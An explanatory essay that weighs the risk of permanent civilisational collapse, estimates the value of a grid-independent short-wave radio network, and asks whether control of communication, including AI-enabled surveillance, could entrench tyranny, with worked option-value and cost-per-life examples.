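Even a collapse of civilisation would probably not lead directly to extinction. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez thinks extinction is "exceedingly unlikely" if half of all people die and infrastructure survives, and still fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, which would leave about 800,000 survivors. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

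Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. The chance would be higher if a long winter or a disease reached every group.

Communication is a minor part of this argument. Rodriguez is more confident about survival if people can talk over long distances, because scattered groups could then find each other. This would matter most after a disaster that had killed nearly everyone.

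Humanity could also survive but never rebuild. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the loss of technical knowledge and the exhaustion of easily mined coal, oil and minerals. A disaster could leave survivors with worse values or a global dictatorship. The philosopher William MacAskill shares the concern about coal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but thinks recovery very likely because survivors would have books, machines to copy, and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible, none of which people had the first time. Nobody can test these opinions, because no global industrial civilisation has collapsed.

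### The 2021 model of losing industry

Denkenberger and colleagues tried to quantify the recovery argument by estimating how much preparing for a loss of electricity and industry would improve the long-term future. They compared this with spending the same money on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can.

The model multiplies the yearly chance of a disaster by the share of humanity's long-term potential it would destroy, the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and the number of years the preparation would last, then divides by the cost. Because every input is uncertain, a computer repeated the calculation up to 32,000 times, drawing each input from a range of values.

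The paper has two versions of the model. The first uses a poll of people at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, supplied the inputs for the second. The table gives the average inputs for a disaster that stops nearly all industry worldwide.

| Input | Version 1 | Version 2 | Basis |
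|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.3% | 0.09% | Judgement, with some evidence on solar storms |
| Long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% | Poll; Sandberg's judgement |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 40% | 3% | Calculated from the poll; Sandberg's judgement |
| Years the preparation lasts | 25 | 20 | Judgement, with some evidence on the life of radio equipment |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million | Rough estimates |

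Multiplying the first four averages gives a gain of about 0.5% of humanity's long-term potential in version 1 and 0.004% in version 2. The gain in version 1 is more than 100 times as large, mainly because the conference audience was much more optimistic than Sandberg about what preparation could achieve. The full model also includes disasters that stop a tenth of the world's industry.

| Spending on preparation | Version 1: value compared with AGI safety | Version 2: value compared with AGI safety |
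|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, with almost nothing spent so far | 5,000 times as much | 20 times as much |
| The average dollar of the full budget | 100 times as much | 0.2 times as much |
| The last dollar of the full budget | 20 times as much | 0.05 times as much |

Both versions give about 99% confidence or more that the next dollar does more good when spent on preparation. For the last dollar, that confidence falls to 88% in version 1 and about 50% in version 2. The first dollars do the most good because they pay for cheap steps, such as giving governments instructions for making hand tools.

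The inputs are much weaker than these percentages suggest. People answered the poll after a presentation on the subject, and could choose only from broad ranges. Half the respondents chose a loss of potential between 10% and 100%, which was counted as 30%. For the smaller disasters, version 1 used a survey about food shortages.

Denkenberger and colleagues call the case for some spending robust because seven inputs in version 1, or four in version 2, would have to be pessimistic at once to reverse it. But this test covers only the next dollar spent, and its pessimistic values come from the ranges the paper had already chosen. The lowest value tested in version 1 for the potential lost in a global disaster was 3%. Someone who thinks civilisation would almost certainly recover might say 0.01%. Using that instead of the average of 16% would reduce the value of preparing for a global loss 1,600-fold.

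The comparison is also five years old, and AI has changed a lot since then. The case for preparation doesn't depend on the comparison, because a government could reasonably pay for both.

### A short-wave network that works without the grid

The model's budget includes about $5 million for radio. Ten large short-wave stations with backup power would transmit across oceans to 4,000 smaller receivers, each connected to a laptop and a printer. About 80% of the world's people would live within roughly 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without motor transport. The first broadcasts would tell people that a plan existed and how to find safe water, food and shelter.

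ALLFED, a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters, has proposed a larger version. According to Rivers, a member of its team, it would have about a dozen central stations, several hundred regional stations with trained operators who could reply, and a few thousand receivers. The regional stations would send signals almost straight up, and these would come back down over the surrounding area, including valleys behind mountains. Power companies could also use the radios while restarting a grid.

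Rivers puts the cost of building and shipping a worldwide network at $2 million to $10 million, but then says total costs could reach tens or hundreds of millions, depending on how dense the network is. Paying and training operators for decades may account for part of the difference.

With 4,000 receivers, there would be one for every 1.6 million people covered. The network could distribute instructions, but families couldn't use it to find each other. People would have to carry the printed sheets from town to town, and others would have to believe the instructions. The equipment would stay unplugged for years to protect it from an electromagnetic pulse, so staff would need to test it regularly, as with backup generators.

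Amateur radio has helped after hurricanes, but nobody has tested whether broadcasts could prevent panic across a continent. The 2021 model estimates the benefit of the radio network together with food research and government planning, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from communication.

### Could control of communication make a tyranny permanent?

The argument about control starts with networks that are working well:

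1. A few companies or governments control nearly all the channels people use.
2. They use this control to stop opponents from organising.
3. Opponents have no other channel that works well enough.
4. The people in power can therefore stay there indefinitely.

There is good evidence that governments try to stop opponents from organising. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors allowed a lot of harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to street protests. Control over network hubs makes such interference easier.

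Cutting off communication doesn't always stop protests. Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the cutoff spread the protests, partly because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, although most households there had no telephone. They knew where to go because people had been meeting at the same church every Monday.

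A ruler can also control every channel in one country without controlling those outside it. In a 2008 essay on totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that freer countries undermined closed regimes by giving people there a better system to compare with their own. A permanent tyranny would therefore be more likely if one government ruled the whole world, or if no outside news could reach its people.

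*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI might remove another limit on rulers. States have had to take some account of their people because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A long internet shutdown is expensive for a government partly because it stops people from working. If machines did most of the work and policing, a government would lose less by cutting off people's internet access, and AI surveillance might let it stop protests before they began.

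The paper also argues that as AI systems come to handle more of people's social and cultural life, network effects could make these systems harder to avoid, until opting out is no longer practical. It adds that a state might regulate AI content to protect people from harm, but would then gain more power over what they can say and hear. Regulation meant to limit one company's control over communication could therefore increase the government's control.

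Kulveit and colleagues offer a theory but don't estimate how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that in these scenarios humans steadily lose influence while AI progresses without interruption. That combination is not certain, since failing institutions might also struggle to supply the chips and electricity that AI needs. Similarly, a months-long blackout would disable much of a ruler's surveillance, so the events that make recovery difficult could also weaken a tyranny.

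### How cheap messaging helps people organise

Modern platforms have also made it much easier to organise against a government. When telephone service between New York and London opened in 1927, a three-minute call cost $75. Today a dissident can send a video to thousands of people abroad for almost nothing.

Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova measured how VK, Russia's main social network, affected the country's protests of 2011. VK had first spread among people who studied with its founder, Pavel Durov, and through them to their home towns, so some cities had more users for reasons that had little to do with politics. They found that 10% more VK users in a city raised the number of protesters by 19%. VK seems to have done this by helping people coordinate rather than by turning them against the government, since support for the government was higher where more people used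 VK.

Cities whose users were divided between social networks had fewer protests. A dominant platform can therefore help an opposition, because everyone is already on it, but it also gives the government a single target. Durov, who later ran Telegram, lost his job at the social network VK in 2014, as businessmen close to the Kremlin took control of it. He said he had refused to give Russia's security service information about the organisers of protests in Ukraine. VK later built Max, the messenger the Russian state now promotes.

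Cheap internet access can also weaken trust in government. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the spread of 3G mobile internet in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, people's confidence in their government fell as 3G arrived, but only where the government did not censor the internet.

These studies are evidence against the idea that modern communication simply concentrates power. But they cover years when many governments were still learning to control the internet. Iran's shutdown in 2026 showed that a state can keep domestic services running while cutting most people off from everything else.

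### How much does private ownership add?

Private ownership of communication platforms probably adds very little to the danger of a failed recovery. A continental blackout would stop open and closed services alike. Closed devices could make local communication somewhat harder, since an erased iPhone has to contact Apple's servers before anyone can use it again, and survivors with solar chargers might be unable to install a Bluetooth messenger. These obstacles are small compared with a shortage of food or transformers.

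A faulty update to a widely used program could disable equipment in many countries at once, as CrowdStrike's did, whether the program is proprietary or open-source.

Private ownership matters more to the argument about control, because an owner can change the rules without asking users, and a government that takes control of the owner gains the same power. Open standards would make it harder for one company to exclude people, but they would do less against a state that controls the cables and can arrest anyone who runs a server. Foreign ownership can protect users from their own government, which is one reason Russia and Iran have pushed people towards domestic apps. Proprietary control probably makes a lasting tyranny somewhat easier to establish, but a state's control of the networks and the police matters much more.

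### When is it worth paying to keep a choice open?

People can be unsure about all of this and still have a good reason to keep some alternatives. If they close a channel and later need it, they may be unable to get it back. Economists call the benefit of delaying such a decision "option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to the idea, gives three conditions: the loss is irreversible, its size is uncertain, and people can learn more by waiting.

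Suppose a broadcaster can sell an old transmitter site today for £4 million. Keeping it for another year costs £1 million, and trials during that year will show whether the digital replacement works in emergencies. There is a 30% chance that it doesn't work, and the old transmitter would then be worth £12 million to the public. If the replacement does work, the transmitter is worth nothing, but the broadcaster can still sell the site for £4 million.

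If the broadcaster has to choose now between selling the transmitter and keeping it for good, it should sell, because selling brings in £4 million while keeping it has an expected value of £3.6 million (30% of £12 million), before the £1 million cost. If it waits for the trials, it has a 30% chance of £12 million and a 70% chance of £4 million. That averages £6.4 million, or £5.4 million after the cost of waiting, so waiting is better than selling or committing to keep it now.

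Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *K* is the value of keeping something and *S* the value of giving it up, the option value is:

E[max(*K*, *S*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*S*])

Here E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the best average result of choosing now. In the example, the difference is £6.4 million minus £4 million, or £2.4 million, which is more than the £1 million it costs to wait. Without the trials, the broadcaster would learn nothing from waiting, and the £1 million would be wasted.

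Option value does not justify keeping every old network. Factories can make more crank radios within months, so losing one model matters little, but a short-wave station is harder to replace once its owner has sold the land and its engineers have retired. The BBC's wartime short-wave broadcasts to Ukraine, for example, depended on transmitters that had survived earlier cuts. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. For communications too, the first step is to estimate how useful the old channel would be.

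### A small example with a large disaster

Suppose a short-wave network costs $30 million and lasts 25 years. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance each year of a months-long blackout across several continents, and that the network would save 100,000 lives in such a blackout. Finally, suppose that one in 1,000 of these disasters leads to permanent collapse, and that the network would prevent one in 100 of those collapses. All these numbers except the cost and lifetime are invented for illustration.

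| Result | 0.1% chance a year | 0.01% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster within 25 years | About 2.5% | About 0.25% |
| Expected lives saved during the disaster | 2,500 | 250 |
| Cost per life saved | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Chance that the network prevents permanent collapse | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 40 million |

A funder willing to pay up to $50,000 to save a life should build the network if the higher probability is right, but not if the lower one is. At either probability, a funder who counts only the lives saved during the disaster could do more good by giving to the best global health charities, which Denkenberger and colleagues estimate save a life for $900 to $7,000.

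The answer changes if future people count equally and a permanent collapse would prevent a trillion lives. The network then costs about $120 per expected life at the higher probability and $1,200 at the lower one, a bargain either way. But these figures also depend on guesses about how often collapse is permanent and how often radio would prevent it. If both guesses are ten times too high, the cost at the lower probability returns to about $60,000 per life, including lives saved during the disaster.

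The network would be easier to justify if people also used it in ordinary emergencies. If it saved 20 lives a year after hurricanes and earthquakes, it would save another 500 lives over 25 years, twice the number expected from the large disaster at the lower probability. Regular use would also show whether the radios worked.
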